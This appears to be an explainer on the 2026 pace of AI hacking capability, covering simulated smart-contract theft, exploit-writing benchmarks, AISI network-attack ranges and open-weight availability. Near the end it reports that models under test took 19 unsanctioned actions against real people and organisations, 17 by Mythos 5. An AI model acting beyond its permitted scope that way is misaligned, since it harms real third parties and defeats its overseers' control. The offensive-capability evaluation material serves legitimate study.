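Claude's exploit writing improved suddenly with Mythos Preview, at least against heavily protected software. Most other measures of AI hacking skill rose along steep curves, with Mythos Preview somewhat above the trend set by earlier models. In a May 2026 post, Cheng and colleagues called the model's exploit writing a "step-change". They called escaping V8's sandbox a "capability cliff" because only Mythos Preview could do it reliably. They also reported that the amount of money Claude models could steal in simulated attacks had grown exponentially from model to model, including Mythos Preview.

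### Simulated theft

The thefts come from SCONE-bench, a benchmark that Xiao, Killian and colleagues introduced in 2025. They built it from 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. A model gets a contract's source code and up to an hour on a private copy of the blockchain. It succeeds if its net gain is at least 0.1 ether or BNB, the blockchains' own currencies.

For the May post, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 exploits reported after January 1, 2026. Every model's training data ended before then, so none could have memorised the answers. Each model had eight attempts at each contract, and its best counted. Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model.

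A total that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. For models before Opus 4.5, the stolen total doubled every 1.1 months, a rate of about 1,900-fold a year. Since then it has doubled every 0.7 months, a rate of about 145,000-fold a year.

When doubling times are this short, small changes in them make a big difference to annual growth. Cheng and colleagues attribute the 1.1 months to the original SCONE-bench post, but the figure in that post is 1.3 months, or only about 600-fold growth a year. The May chart covers only Anthropic's models and uses newer contracts, which may explain the difference.

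Growth like this can't continue on a fixed set of contracts. Another year at the faster rate would turn $35 million into about $5 trillion, far more than the twelve contracts hold. Mythos Preview had also exploited all twelve, so a later model could only do better by taking more from each. Anthropic could add richer contracts, but part of any increase would then come from the larger amount available to steal.

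A few large contracts also dominate the totals. In the original tests on recent contracts, two flaws accounted for 92% of the money. Xiao and colleagues found that an exploit's value depended mainly on how much money the contract held and wasn't meaningfully linked to the exploit's complexity. In about a year, the share of these contracts that AI could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, or 28-fold, while the total value of the exploits rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, or 920-fold.

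Skill still affects the dollar figure. GPT-5 took $1.12 million through one flaw, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same one by attacking many more of the contracts that shared it. But the large sums come from contracts that somebody had already robbed. When the team ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, they found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total, and GPT-5's search alone cost $3,476.

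Mythos Preview doesn't look like much of a jump on this test. Its total was about 75% higher than the next model's, which is roughly 17 days of progress at the doubling rate Cheng and colleagues report.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Attacks with several steps are one reason both descriptions can be true. If any step fails, the whole attack fails, so modest gains at each step multiply. The table illustrates this with hypothetical numbers, assuming five equally difficult steps that succeed or fail independently.

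| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

A tester who saw only the first and last rows would probably report a breakthrough, even though the underlying skill rose by the same amount from each row to the next. Scores from two successive models can't show whether progress was gradual or sudden, because a steep curve and a sudden jump can both fit them. In the June study of N-days, proofs of concept rose more evenly from model to model than exploits, which require more steps. This fits the gradual account fairly well.

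ExploitBench fits this explanation less well. The earlier models got no further than V8's sandbox, which suggests one very hard step rather than five moderately hard ones. A model that always fails at one step can't complete the attack, however good it is at the others. Getting past that step is a real jump in what an attacker can do, even if the model's general coding skill improved smoothly.

### Exploits before Mythos Preview

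Models could write working exploits before Mythos Preview, at least for smaller programs. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan described giving Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Across six challenges with different defences and goals, the models wrote more than 40 distinct exploits between them. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four.

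Most of the challenges took less than an hour. Heelan gave each model ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest challenge took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens. According to the June N-day study, such work "has likely been possible for a while".

This is hard to reconcile with the May post, in which Cheng and colleagues write that February's strongest models "could only barely develop exploits" in simulations with most defences disabled. Heelan's models had already written dozens of exploits in January with modern defences enabled.

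Much of the difference comes from the choice of target. Heelan points out that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the defences, as most exploits written by people do.

Time and tools also mattered. GPT-5.2's most impressive result took longer than ExploitGym's two-hour limit. Heelan built agents specifically for writing exploits, whereas ExploitGym ran each model in its developer's recommended harness, such as Claude Code. The best QuickJS results also came from an OpenAI model, while Anthropic's account of the jump relies heavily on comparisons with earlier Claude models.

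The claim about February's models is therefore reasonable for browsers and operating systems but too broad for software in general. Heelan wanted to see how the models would do against V8 or Firefox, and three months later Mythos Preview was writing exploits for Firefox's engine. That was a large advance, but it extended a skill models already had.

### Tests by the AI Security Institute

The best outside evidence on pace comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures progress by the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

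In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. That is very fast, but far slower than the SCONE-bench rates. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on ordinary software engineering, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. Its test was also running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

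Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the size of the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The index includes ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench, so it is not independent of the results in Cheng's post. If the estimate is right, the old trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026.

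AISI also runs simulated attacks on company networks. The best known, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, and a joint assessment with its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), added results from the summer:

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks, out of 10 attempts |
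|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 |
| Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

From Opus 4.6 to the first Mythos Preview, the average number of steps rose by about a third, but full attacks went from none to three in ten attempts. There was also considerable progress between the two versions of Mythos Preview, which the public knew as one model. The newer version completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, after the first version had failed.

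AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports tests on the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network had taken five months to build. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, but took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

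Going from no successes to a perfect record looks very sudden, but the same OpenAI models differed much less on the short, separate tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both. These tests differ from AISI's, so the scores can't be multiplied to predict the Zero Energy result, but the pattern fits the five-step arithmetic.

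### Sceptics' objections

Anthropic benefits commercially when people believe its models are unusually powerful. That is a good reason to discount its more dramatic language, but AISI found a similar jump in its own tests. Some sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its release led to no catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On newer, harder tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead.

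The objection that Anthropic selected its most impressive examples is more persuasive, at least for finding flaws. The security startup AISLE claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it, so this doesn't show that the small models could have found the flaws unaided.

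The results from curl, a heavily checked code library, are harder to dismiss. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier AI tools had. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws may lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. This evidence is about finding flaws, so it doesn't undermine the case for a jump in exploit writing.

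The most serious objection is that the simulated networks have no active defenders. The Last Ones also has no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy is better protected, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Heelan explains that a model can work on an exploit offline and fail as often as its budget allows. Extra attempts help much less inside a live network, where one mistake can alert the defenders and end the operation. Irregular found almost no progress on evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. GPT-6 Astra also had no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but Irregular still considered it a meaningful risk to real systems.

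Tests have already involved real systems by accident. In one 2026 evaluation, AISI found that models being tested had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

### Did Mythos-level models become widely available?

Cheng and colleagues predicted on May 22 that Mythos-level models would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, between late November 2026 and late May 2027. In one sense this happened within three weeks, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on June 9.

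But the public did not get Mythos-level hacking help. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 passed risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic made the safeguards strict at first, so they also caught some legitimate security work.

Rival companies caught up within months. By August, four publicly released models with private weights had completed The Last Ones, according to CAISI, although testers had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users face. SecurityWeek wrote in September that OpenAI had reported a perfect score on ExploitBench for Astra. OpenAI also said that when it tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

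Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a stricter test of the forecast because users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If that lag holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from these results whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps.

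The strongest candidate that summer was Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on July 16 and planned to make open-weight by July 27. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits. But it didn't achieve code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while Mythos Preview had done so on 21. It also had no verified successes on the harder of two test sets in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

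The forecast was therefore right, and even too cautious, about public access to models as capable as Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues also expected writing exploits to take far less expertise as such models spread. This second prediction depends on people using them without effective safeguards. Kimi K3 had not reached Mythos Preview's level by the summer, but the forecast period runs until May 2027.
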